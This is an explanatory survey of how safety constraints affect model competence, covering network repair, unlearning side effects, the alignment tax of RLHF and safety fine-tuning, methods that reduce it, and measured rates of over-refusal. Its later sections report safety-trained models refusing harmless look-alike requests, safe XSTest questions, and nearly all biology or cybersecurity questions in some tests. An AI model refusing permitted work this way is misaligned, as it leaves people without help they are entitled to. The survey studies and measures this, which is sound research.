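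In *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics*, Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023) use constrained optimisation to change one layer of a network that controls a powered ankle, to limit how fast the ankle may turn. REASSURE, the method from *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, instead adds small patch networks that act only near the failures.

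| | Failures fixed | Safe cases broken |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained optimisation | 98% | 0.19% |
| Retraining | 98% | 0.28% |
| Fine-tuning | 88% | 2.47% |
| REASSURE | 19% | 85% |

Retraining did almost as well as constrained optimisation here, but it didn't guarantee the result. Constrained optimisation did, but only for the samples it used, and it took up to ten hours to repair a network with 256 units per layer. The table also shows only whether safe cases stayed safe. In their later study, Majd and colleagues measured how accurately a repaired ankle controller predicted the right movement in situations that had already been safe. Its error rose by 2%, 7% and 30% in three tests, so a repair can preserve safety in those situations and still make the controller worse at its task.

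Later work reduced drawdown in some kinds of network. In *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, Nawas, Tao and Thakur changed only the last layer of image classifiers built on the transformer, the design most language models also use. Their combined method fine-tunes that layer briefly, then uses a linear programme to fix the remaining errors. It repaired up to 10,000 images and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Fine-tuning every layer until all the images were classified correctly reduced accuracy by 77 to 82 points, nearly all of the original accuracy. On ResNet152, an older type of network, the combined method also reduced accuracy by 78 points, and the linear programme alone reduced it by 11.

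### Failures that begin several steps earlier

All these guarantees apply to one output at a time, but a policy may make its mistake well before a collision. For example, an arm may already be moving too fast to stop before it hits a glass. The repair then has to change an earlier action.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that repairs a controller by working backward from possible violations. The program divides the possible situations into small cells and calculates which cells the system could reach. When it finds a possible violation, it looks for a different action that would avoid it. If none exists, it goes back one step and looks for a safe sequence of two actions, then three, and so on. A patch then changes the controller's action in the chosen cells and leaves it unchanged everywhere else.

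In a test on five cruise controllers trained by reinforcement learning, the repair made all five provably safe within the mathematical model of the cars. It changed 8 to 13% of their behaviour, while three fine-tuning methods changed 41 to 97%. The controllers' average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, so obeying the constraint didn't require losing performance.

Another controller had no violations in 1,000 simulated runs, but the program couldn't prove it safe. Changing 39 cells was enough to obtain a proof. The suspected failure may have been too rare to show up in the runs, or it may have been an artifact of the program's cautious estimates. So far, the method works only for systems that a few variables can describe, which excludes policies that act on camera images.

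Many other methods alternate between repair and a search for remaining failures. According to *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023), this loop always ends for some restricted problems but not in general. Kresse and colleagues prove that their loop ends, partly because there are only finitely many cells and actions to try.

### Removing knowledge from language models

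The closest counterpart for language models is unlearning, further training meant to remove specified knowledge, such as private data or instructions for making a weapon. *PRUNE* (2025) treats unlearning in neural networks as a repair problem. Efficacy is then how much of the target knowledge the model loses, and drawdown is how much other knowledge it loses in the process.

*PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) tests how far the damage spreads by making models unlearn 100 sets of Wikipedia passages on ten subjects. It measures perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text, and checks the results for one model with a multiple-choice quiz. The table shows results for gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the target passages badly and does nothing to protect other knowledge.

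| | Perplexity after unlearning, relative to before | Quiz accuracy before | Quiz accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target passages | 4.97 times | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same subject | 3.49 times | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other subjects | 2.31 times | 59.0% | 56.2% |

For each percentage point of accuracy the model lost on the target passages, it lost about 0.4 points on the same subject and 0.3 on other subjects. The loss on other subjects may matter most in total, because those subjects cover far more knowledge than the target.

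Two gentler methods removed less, raising perplexity on the target passages by at most 65%. Like safety taxes, these side effects are comparable only at the same level of removal. Su and colleagues therefore divide the logarithm of the perplexity increase on other text by that on the target. A ratio of 0 means no side effects, and 1 means that perplexity rose as much on the other text as on the target. Based on the averages in the table, the ratio is about 0.78 for other text on the same subject and 0.52 for text on other subjects.

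Damage can be much more concentrated among facts similar to the one being unlearned. In an example from *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), making a model unlearn that Paris is the capital of France also made it unlearn that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly. The paper also cites evidence that retraining on unrelated biology text can bring back hazardous biology facts that a model had supposedly unlearned.

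This is a serious problem for subjects with both harmless and dangerous uses. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that standard methods work well on isolated knowledge, such as biographies of invented authors, but badly damage harmless expertise close to a hazardous topic. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) also found the largest losses in examples whose internal representations were closest to the target. It proposes rehearsing those examples more often during unlearning, much as Zhou and colleagues' second method keeps imitating the original policy around the corrected behaviour.

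Developers can partly predict the damage. Su and colleagues trained a program to estimate it from features such as the similarity between the target and other texts. For gradient ascent on one model, the best versions of the program explained about 70 to 80% of the variation in damage on subjects it hadn't trained on. A developer could use such estimates to choose a narrower target, or to decide which neighbouring knowledge to test and rehearse.

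### When repair is the right tool

Repair works best when the failures are few, well specified, and correctable with a small change. In a docking task, Kresse and colleagues made one controller provably safe by changing 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

As the list of failures grows, a small repair may reduce accuracy more or become impossible. Nawas and colleagues' combined method lowered one model's accuracy by 0.08 percentage points when it repaired 2,000 images of four kinds of object, and by 0.74 points when it repaired 10,000 images of 20 kinds. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's test, the program proved that two of the ten layers could not be changed individually to fix all 752 photographs.

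Repair is a poor choice when the unwanted habit affects most of the policy's behaviour. If the demonstrators shoved glasses aside in almost every scene, the engineer would have to list nearly all the scenes as failures and supply a safe action for each. The policy would still shove glasses aside in any scene left off the list, because repair is designed to preserve behaviour that nobody has marked as wrong. New demonstrations or constrained reinforcement learning would suit that case better.

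The violation rate alone doesn't show whether a policy needs a small repair or has to learn the task differently. In Zhou and colleagues' hill-climbing test, every plotted run of the original policy broke the new speed limit, yet the repaired policy took only 1.1 more steps than the original. An arm that shoves glasses in half of its episodes, however, may need a different technique. A better check is to run the policy with a safety filter and record where the filter intervenes and how much it changes each action. Small corrections in one part of the task suggest that a repair is enough, while large corrections throughout suggest that the policy has to relearn the task.

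A developer can list facts to remove from a language model, but a general rule against harmful answers is much harder to turn into a list. People can word a harmful request in countless ways, and the knowledge behind a harmful answer often has harmless uses.

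## Safety training after pretraining in language models

Developers usually teach a language model to refuse harmful requests through examples rather than a list of those requests. They train the pretrained model further on sample requests with acceptable replies, or reward it for acceptable replies, and rely on the behaviour carrying over to new requests. This training changes the same parameters that the model uses for translation and mathematics.

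A rule against harmful answers doesn't require a model to lose abilities such as algebra. If a model gets worse at algebra after safety training, the training caused the decline rather than the rule.

### The alignment tax

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) tested for a loss of task competence without retraining the models. Before each problem, the researchers added a prompt presenting the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. On programming problems, small models did significantly worse with the prompt, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better.

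In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found a loss of task competence in much larger models after training. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on replies that people had written. They then trained a reward model to predict which of several replies people would prefer, and used reinforcement learning to increase the reward it gave, a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The table shows scores for the largest, 175-billion-parameter model when the prompt included a few solved examples.

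| | GPT-3 | After written replies | After RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD v2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Plausible continuations (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows their remedy, a form of rehearsal in which they also trained the model during RLHF to predict text from its original pretraining data. This recovered most of the lost ability, and people liked the replies just as much. A stronger KL penalty worked less well. In a smaller model, even a penalty 100 times the usual strength failed to restore the two reading scores, and it reduced the reward.

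Some of the apparent loss may have come from a change in how the model answered. Without solved examples in the prompt, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 15.2 despite the rehearsal, but with four examples it fell by only two points. Four examples would be unlikely to restore a lost ability to reason about a passage. DROP scores each reply by its overlap with a short reference answer, so a model trained to reply in full sentences can understand the passage and still score badly.

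These losses also provide little evidence of how much a safety constraint reduces competence, because Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness in their training data, and the resulting model often followed harmful instructions. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes models trained to be both helpful and harmless. Small models suffered "severe" alignment taxes, or losses in task performance. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on tests that didn't include solved examples and did about as well as before on tests that did.

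Larger models can still lose competence after pretraining. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared pretrained models with their finished versions on linguistic tests in 101 languages. Accuracy fell by 1.0 points in Qwen 3.5, 1.7 in the much smaller Llama 3 8B, and 9.5 in Gemma 4, which has 31 billion parameters. These figures cover everything the developers did after pretraining, so safety training may account for only a small part of the declines.

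### Averaging the old and new weights

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked several abilities of a three-billion-parameter language model while training it to be helpful and harmless. In each round, the language model wrote several replies to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the researchers fine-tuned the language model on the chosen replies. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension fell steadily. Common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined, so testing only common sense early in training would have missed the losses in other abilities.

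They then compared ways to reduce the loss. These included stopping early, penalising changes to the parameters, training only a small set of added parameters, and penalising changes to the model's outputs. All of them protected the old abilities at some cost in reward. The best trade-off came from a much simpler method, which averages the parameters from before and after RLHF:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

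Here θ₀ is the model before RLHF, θ is the model after it, and α lies between 0 and 1. Averaging helps because reward and reading ability don't both change in proportion to α, so a mixture can keep more of both than a proportional trade-off would allow. Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which by this formula gives the trained model a fifth of the weight. In their tests, this value consistently reduced the tax without hurting alignment.

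Averaging only the layers nearest the input raised both the reward and the scores on older tasks. The proposed explanation is that every task needs what these layers do, such as representing words. The two versions of the model may rely on different clues to do this, and an average that uses both sets is less likely to fail. This led to a version of the method that divides the network into three parts and chooses a separate α for each, maximising reward while keeping the average α fixed.

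Lin and colleagues applied this version to Zephyr-7B-β, a published chat model. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9, and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. The gains are small but consistent, so at least part of Zephyr's earlier loss was avoidable. They acknowledge that their method doesn't eliminate the alignment tax.

Rehearsal did less well here than it had for Ouyang and colleagues. It did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with up to four times as much replayed pretraining text as RLHF data. The paper notes that the replayed text was only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, so most of what the model had learned went unrehearsed.

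### The Safety Tax study

Large reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied s1.1-32B, a reasoning model made by training the chat model Qwen-32B-instruct to imitate worked solutions. They fine-tuned all its parameters for five passes over 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe replies.

The study used two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, created for the study, the chain of thought is always the sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In the sample from SafeChain, an existing dataset, the model reasons at length about each request before replying. The first three columns show accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a wider set of mathematics problems (MATH500). The last column shows how often the model gave harmful answers to 1,000 test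 requests from BeaverTails.

| | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training the model to reason weakened its earlier safety training, and the share of harmful answers rose from 16.7% to 60.4%. Safety training with DirectRefusal, which took only ten minutes on eight processors, then almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse on every benchmark than it had been before it learned to reason.

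One likely reason is that DirectRefusal teaches the model to think briefly as well as to refuse. All 1,000 examples are harmful requests in which thinking stops after one sentence, so none show the model that it should still think at length about mathematics.

The loss from SafeChain is smaller and less certain. AIME24 has only 30 problems, and the model solved nine of them instead of twelve. That difference of three problems accounts for nearly half of the seven-point drop in average accuracy, because the average gives AIME24 as much weight as the 500 problems of MATH500. Still, accuracy fell on all three tests.

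The measure of harm is also broad. In one example, someone asks for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. The classifier marks the original model's answer as harmful, although any large dictionary includes the word. After SafeChain training, the model still tries to answer but no longer gives the right word, and the classifier marks that reply as harmful too.

### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

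Huang and colleagues concluded that a trade-off between reasoning and safety seems "unavoidable" when safety training follows reasoning training. They repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models built from the same chat model. Each table cell gives accuracy on GPQA, then the share of harmful answers.

| | s1.1-32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | LIMO-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 58.6% / 60.4% | 55.6% / 50.7% | 49.5% / 29.5% |
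| After DirectRefusal | 35.4% / 0.8% | 40.4% / 6.3% | 34.9% / 1.2% |
| After SafeChain | 51.5% / 30.8% | 54.6% / 42.1% | 41.4% / 30.5% |

Training the DeepSeek model on SafeChain reduced its GPQA accuracy by only one percentage point, or two questions out of 198. But harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%, so this result doesn't show that a model can be made safe with little loss of accuracy. Huang and colleagues suggest that the accuracy loss was small because a DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so they resembled what the trained model would already have written.

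LIMO-32B fits the idea of a trade-off less well, because it lost competence without becoming safer. After SafeChain training, it answered 16 fewer science questions correctly and gave slightly more harmful answers.

SafeChain had reported that its dataset improved reasoning on some benchmarks. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Huang and colleagues used only 1,000 examples, all harmful requests, from a dataset of about 40,000. They also used only supervised fine-tuning, and they say that their findings may not apply to reinforcement learning. Their experiments show that this way of training can greatly reduce reasoning performance. Three later methods reached similar safety with a smaller loss, which shows that some of this loss is avoidable.

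### Safety examples in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, followed up the suggestion about familiar examples. Before safety training, they ask the model itself to rewrite each example:

1. The model receives the original chain of thought and expresses it in its own words.
2. It does the same with the final reply.
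3. A filter rejects any rewrite that runs past 5,000 tokens or comments on the instructions, and the original text takes its place.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the result in the usual way.

They tested this on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B, with three datasets. DirectRefusal is the one from the Safety Tax study. R1-ACT gives every chain of thought the same three steps, and STAR-1 has more varied reasoning based on written policies. The reasoning column shows the average of four benchmarks, and the safe replies column shows the average of three tests that include attempts to trick the model. The final row shows results from training only a small set of added parameters (a form of LoRA).

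| | Reasoning | Safe replies | Harmful answers, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 57.8% | 38.3% | 55.1% |
| DirectRefusal, original | 18.5% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7% | 96.3% | 1.9% |
| R1-ACT, original | 21.1% | 98.4% | 40.0% |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 42.3% | 98.4% | 39.9% |
| STAR-1, original | 40.7% | 98.4% | 17.1% |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 44.1% | 98.1% | 4.8% |
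| DirectRefusal, rewritten, LoRA | 59.2% | 98.7% | 4.7% |

R1-ACT provides the cleanest comparison, because rewriting doubled reasoning accuracy with almost no change in safety. With DirectRefusal, some of the recovered accuracy came with a loss of safety, and safe replies on the test with the most elaborate tricks fell from 98.8% to 91.2%. The same happened with s1.1-32B. Its reasoning accuracy was 68.4% before safety training and 47.0% after, and rewriting raised it to 60.1% but lowered safe replies on that test from 91.6% to 82.0%.

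Rewriting helped DirectRefusal and R1-ACT far more than STAR-1. The first two repeat a fixed pattern in every example, so much of the benefit may come from breaking up that pattern, whichever model does the rewriting. A comparison with examples rewritten by a different model would help show whether the choice of model matters.

The LoRA result is the strongest evidence that safety training doesn't have to reduce competence. The model gave safe replies 98.7% of the time and reasoned at least as well as before. The comparison run, which used LoRA with the original examples, scored exactly the same on all three safety tests as the model before safety training, as if the training had done nothing. Without a working comparison, it's unclear how much of the success came from rewriting the examples and how much from LoRA.

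### Updates that leave general ability alone

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, leave the examples alone and restrict how the parameters may change. Most of a language model's layers multiply their input by a matrix of weights W. Let K be a matrix whose columns are the inputs that a layer receives during general tasks, so that the layer's outputs are WK. If safety training adds a change Δ to the weights, then

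$$(W+\Delta)K=WK+\Delta K$$

A change Δ leaves the outputs on general tasks the same if ΔK = 0, that is, if Δ lies in the null space of K. The method therefore removes the part of each safety update that would alter these outputs.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, with weights (2, 3), and general tasks use only the first input. A general task with input (1, 0) gives an output of 2. A safety update that changes the weights by (−0.5, −1) would lower that output to 1.5. Projecting the update so that it leaves the first weight unchanged gives (0, −1), which keeps the general output at 2 but still lowers the output for a harmful request with input (0.2, 1) from 3.4 to 2.4.

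In a real model, general tasks use every direction to some extent, so Niu and colleagues treat a direction as free if the tasks barely use it. This makes the protection approximate. They collected the inputs from 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and programming, so the protection covers abilities that resemble those examples. They then trained two chat models with GRPO, using a separate safety classifier for the reward. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first two columns give the share of harmful requests that succeeded, and the others give accuracy on mathematics problems, from school to olympiad level.

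| | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 13.8% | 41.9% | 81.7% | 74.8% | 37.8% |
| W-DOOR | 0.5% | 15.0% | 57.9% | 37.2% | 15.2% |
| BFPO | 11.3% | 34.3% | 83.9% | 74.6% | 36.4% |
| Null-space method | 0.5% | 19.5% | 82.0% | 75.1% | 39.0% |

W-DOOR, an earlier method, allowed the same share of HarmBench requests as the null-space method, but it halved the model's accuracy on MATH, which the null-space method didn't reduce. W-DOOR was 4.5 points safer on SORRY-Bench, though that would hardly justify the loss in MATH accuracy. BFPO, another earlier method, preserved MATH accuracy as the null-space method did, but it changed the model's safety much less.

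On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the null-space method cut the success rate of HarmBench requests from 7.5% to 0.2% and preserved most abilities. The largest loss was in instruction-following, which wasn't one of the three kinds of task the method was meant to protect. The model's win rate there fell from 96.2% to 93.2%.

Both models had already had safety training, so they were an easier case for the method than s1.1-32B. They gave few harmful answers on most tests at the start, and the method had to refine their existing refusal behavior.

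Researchers also have to choose how strongly to protect general ability. When Niu and colleagues increased the sample from 500 to 2,000 examples, general ability improved but safety tended to fall, because more examples leave fewer free directions for the safety updates.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

SAVeR², a method from Sun and colleagues, trains for safety and reasoning at the same time. After a short round of fine-tuning on 100 safety examples, the model is trained on a mixture of harmful requests, mathematics, programming and other questions. A program checks the mathematical answers and runs the code. For harmful requests, a language model grades whether the chain of thought assesses the danger, whether the whole response is free of harmful content, whether the chain of thought agrees with the answer, and whether the answer offers useful advice. These grades are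 less reliable than checks of mathematical answers, so a second language model first writes guidelines for each request.

Each training step computes two directions of change, g_s to improve safety and g_r to improve reasoning. If they conflict, the method removes the part of the safety step that opposes reasoning:

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min(0,\ g_s\cdot g_r)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

Suppose the reasoning direction g_r is (1, 0) and the safety step g_s is (−2, 1). Their dot product is −2, so the method adds 2 × (1, 0) to the safety step and gets (0, 1), which no longer opposes reasoning. If the dot product is positive, the method leaves the safety step unchanged. Unlike the null-space method, which also blocks changes that would improve general tasks, this method blocks only changes that harm reasoning. The guarantee holds only for very small steps and for the problems in the current batch,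 so some loss of reasoning ability can still build up.

In a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, average safety rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while general ability fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. Ordinary GRPO with a single reward for safe responses scored lower on both measures, with 78.7 for safety and 61.8 for general ability, as did PPO, with 83.5 and 62.1.

The model lost little on average but more in programming. Its score on LiveCodeBench fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, while its score on a test of general knowledge rose by nearly two points. After the same method was applied to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, the share of test cases in which its reasoning was safe rose from 38.0% to 73.0%, and its general knowledge score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

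It isn't clear how much the projection contributes. Without it, the seven-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% instead of 93.1% in mathematics and 32.5% instead of 33.7% in programming. The programming scores are consistent with a test of 166 problems, so that difference would be two problems. Leaving out the ordinary reasoning problems lowered the mathematics score by the same amount and the programming score by three times as much. Rehearsing these problems, the remedy from 2022, may therefore preserve at least as much of the model's ability as the projection does.

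### How far the model moves

The three methods impose much the same constraint as the Safety Tax study but reduce competence far less. They change either the form of the safety data or how much training changes the model on harmless tasks.

Xie and colleagues tested the connection with distance directly. As they increased the number of original DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, the model's answers to mathematics problems became less like those of the untrained model, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. They then kept the total at 600 and replaced the originals with rewritten examples. The answers became more like the untrained model's again, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. (Two runs that seem to have used the same 600 original examples scored 16.4% and 29.0%, so the exact figures are unreliable.)

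This doesn't prove that distance causes the loss. The loss could also produce the distance, since a model that starts to get problems wrong will write different answers from the original. The rewriting experiment is better evidence because the researchers changed the examples, and the distance and the loss both changed as a result.

Distance also has to be measured on the right inputs. Niu and colleagues found that their method moved the parameters further than ordinary GRPO did, with or without a KL penalty, but changed the model's internal representations on general tasks about as little as GRPO with the penalty. GRPO without the penalty made the model safe but damaged its general ability. Adding the penalty protected that ability but made the model much less safe. As with robots, the penalty preserved unsafe habits along with useful skills. A model can change a great deal on harmful requests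 and stay competent elsewhere if it changes little on other inputs.

A small amount of safety data can change how a model responds to harmful requests. After fine-tuning on ten examples, s1.1-7B gave safe replies 88 to 98% of the time, up from 38%. Xie and colleagues infer that the model already contained knowledge of which requests were harmful and that the training mainly activated it. If so, most of the 1,000 examples in the Safety Tax study added little safety while moving the model further from its original reasoning. Even with ten examples, however, the model began to refuse many harmless requests.

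The strictness of the constraint matters too. Models trained on rewritten examples were somewhat less resistant to tricks, and the null-space method became less safe as it protected more general ability. To measure how much of the Safety Tax result came from the constraint, a researcher could train s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmless questions, each with a one-sentence chain of thought and a short, helpful answer. If the model's mathematical ability collapsed in the same way, the refusals would not be the cause.

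## Which abilities degrade first

Most studies of safety training test a model only before and after training. This shows which abilities fell most, but not which fell first. Suppose a model loses three points in algebra early in training and no more after that, while its translation score holds steady until halfway and then drops ten points. Translation would look more fragile in the before-and-after scores, but a developer who stopped training before the halfway point would have lost points only in algebra.

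To find the order in which abilities degrade, researchers have to test saved copies of the model from successive points in training, or apply the constraint at several strengths. Lin and colleagues did this and found that translation and reading fell steadily during RLHF, while common sense at first improved. Later studies of this kind bear on three possible explanations for the order. Behaviour near the constraint's boundary may degrade first, because safety training acts on it most directly. Long or difficult tasks may degrade first, because small errors accumulate. Abilities missing from the later training data may also degrade first, because the model is no longer trained on them.

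### Mathematics and general knowledge at five strengths

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, made the strength of training adjustable after the training was over. They added one layer to a model and trained only that layer to prefer some replies over others. For each token, a program then computes the model's scores for every possible next token with the new layer and without it, and mixes them:

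$$h=\lambda\,h_{\text{trained}}+(1-\lambda)\,h_{\text{original}}$$

A λ of 0 gives the original model, 1 gives the trained one, and 2 doubles the shift between them. For example, suppose a reply can start in only two ways, and the original model uses the first 10% of the time and the trained model 30% of the time. A λ of 2 raises the figure to 62%.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

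| λ | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | Llama3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.2% | 71.4% | 57.0% | 59.8% |
| 0.5 | 77.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% | 59.8% |
| 1 | 72.7% | 70.4% | 60.7% | 59.9% |
| 1.5 | 69.0% | 70.0% | 57.9% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 65.5% | 69.3% | 54.7% | 60.0% |

The Qwen model's mathematics score began to fall at the lowest strength and dropped 16.7 points in total, while its general knowledge score dropped 2.1. The Llama model's mathematics score rose at first and ended 2.3 points below its starting level, and its general knowledge score didn't fall. Both models went through the same kind of training, so the order of loss depends on the model as well as the ability.

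The training targeted helpfulness and honesty as well as harmlessness, so these losses can't be attributed to a safety constraint. The answer format may also matter. MMLU only requires choosing between given answers, whereas GSM8K requires a written solution, and the prompts contained no solved examples to show the expected form. Some of the Qwen model's loss could therefore be a change in style, as with the DROP scores that Ouyang and colleagues reported.

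### Requests near the boundary

Over-refusal is a loss of competence on harmless tasks that resemble the forbidden ones. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tracked it while fine-tuning three pretrained models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. As training went on, the models refused more harmful requests, but also more harmless look-alikes, such as a question about how to "kill" a running Python program. By the end, the two larger models refused over 90% of the harmful requests, and refusals of look-alikes had passed 20%. Lu and colleagues report that the models kept their general abilities.

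Their explanation is that a training step on one prompt, x, also changes the model's response to another prompt, x′, roughly in proportion to how similarly the model treats the two:

$$\Delta P(\text{refuse}\mid x')\ \propto\ K(x',x)$$

K measures how much changing the parameters to alter the response to x also alters the response to x′. Lu and colleagues estimated it for 25 harmful prompts, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. The similarity between harmful prompts and look-alikes was high at the start and stayed high, so training the model to refuse harmful prompts also pushed it to refuse look-alikes. The probability of refusal reached about 10% in the early and middle parts of training even for a question about how hurricanes form. This result comes from a single prompt, so it only hints that ordinary questions are affected too.

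In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) varied the amount of safety data and the form of the replies. Each reply contained a refusal, a reason why the request was dangerous, or both. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B then answered XSTest's safe questions, which sound dangerous but are harmless.

| Safety examples | Refusal only | Refusal and reason | Reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 39% | 71% |
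| 512 | 32% | 37% | 75% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 36% | 71% |
| 2,048 | 16% | 35% | 70% |

Trained with bare refusals, the model complied with no more than 3% of harmful requests after 256 examples. The next 1,792 examples could therefore add very little safety, but they cut the share of safe questions it answered by two thirds. The absolute figures overstate how often the model refused, because the grading program counted any reply containing a warning as a refusal.

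Abilities far from the boundary hardly depended on the form of the replies. With 256 examples, the average score over six general tests was 53.9 for bare refusals, 54.1 for refusals with reasons and 53.3 for reasons alone. This comparison doesn't include the untrained model, so all three versions may have lost some general ability that it can't reveal. It does show that a change in the safety data can move behaviour at the boundary by 32 points while moving general ability by less than one.

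Another of their experiments shows how local the damage can be. Kim and Kim attached a refusal only to training replies where the request contained a chosen word, about 51 of the 256, and gave reasons alone in the rest. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, down from 88%, while its answers to questions about drugs, killing and stealing barely changed. Each figure rests on 50 questions, so the drop is eight questions, but the four other words they tried showed drops too. (For "money" the result is less clean, because the model answered fewer money questions whichever word carried the refusal.)

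Safety training usually increases over-refusal. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety data in mathematics training and found that safer models generally refused more harmless requests. But adding safety data can also reduce over-refusal. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) provides the clearest example. When one safety dataset was enlarged from 500 to 3,000 examples, over-refusal nearly disappeared, with little effect on other abilities. The proposed reason is that the larger set covered a wider range of harmful and harmless requests.

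How often a model wrongly refuses harmless requests after safety training seems to depend largely on the harmless examples in its training data. In *Safety for Whom?*, a model trained to refuse political manipulation became much safer on unrelated harmful requests, but its refusals of safe XSTest questions rose from 2% to 74%. Adding pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, cut false refusals on the harmless half of new pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%, but also lowered correct refusals on the harmful half from 91.9% to 87.7%. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) also found that harmless training data reduces over-refusal most when it resembles the harmful requests.

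General data also reduces over-refusal. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a study of a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, kept the number of refusal examples fixed and raised the share of general data from 10% to 50%. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% to 5.9%, then rose to 11.8% when the share reached 60%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 34 prompts, so the rise would be only two more refusals. The earlier fall, which would be from 11 refusals to 2, is more convincing. Safety weakened once the share of general data reached 40%.

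### Over-refusal in current models

On broad tests, leading models now refuse very few harmless requests. In its September 2026 system card, a document describing a model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic reports how often its models refused appropriate requests on sensitive subjects. Claude Fable 5.1 refused none through the programming interface and 0.34% on the claude.ai website, compared with 0.09% and 0.47% for Claude Opus 5, and 0.59% and 1.54% for Claude Sonnet 5. On ordinary medical questions in nine languages, *HealMed* (2026) found explicit refusals in 0.06% of replies from GPT-5.4 and in none from Gemini 3 Flash.

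The figures are very different in subjects close to a serious danger. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested biology research prompts, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused the harmless ones 91.7% of the time. There were only 12 such prompts, with five attempts at each, so the figure covers a narrow set of questions. Across harmless and riskier prompts together, DeepSeek R1 refused none and Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6%. A low refusal rate can also depend on how the prompts are framed. Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% of them in their standard framing and 86.7% in another.

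An over-refusal rate means little without a description of the requests, because the same model can score very low on one set and very high on another. Claude Fable 5 refused 0.01% of requests in Anthropic's own test through the programming interface. But the testing company Vals AI reported that it refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (June 2026). Artificial Analysis, another testing company, found that a weaker model took over on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Such switching comes from safeguards around the model, so these results describe the whole product, and retraining the model might not change them.

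Making a model better at refusing harmful requests can also make it refuse more harmless ones. Anthropic says in its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 that, on coding tasks related to cyberattacks, the model refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless requests.

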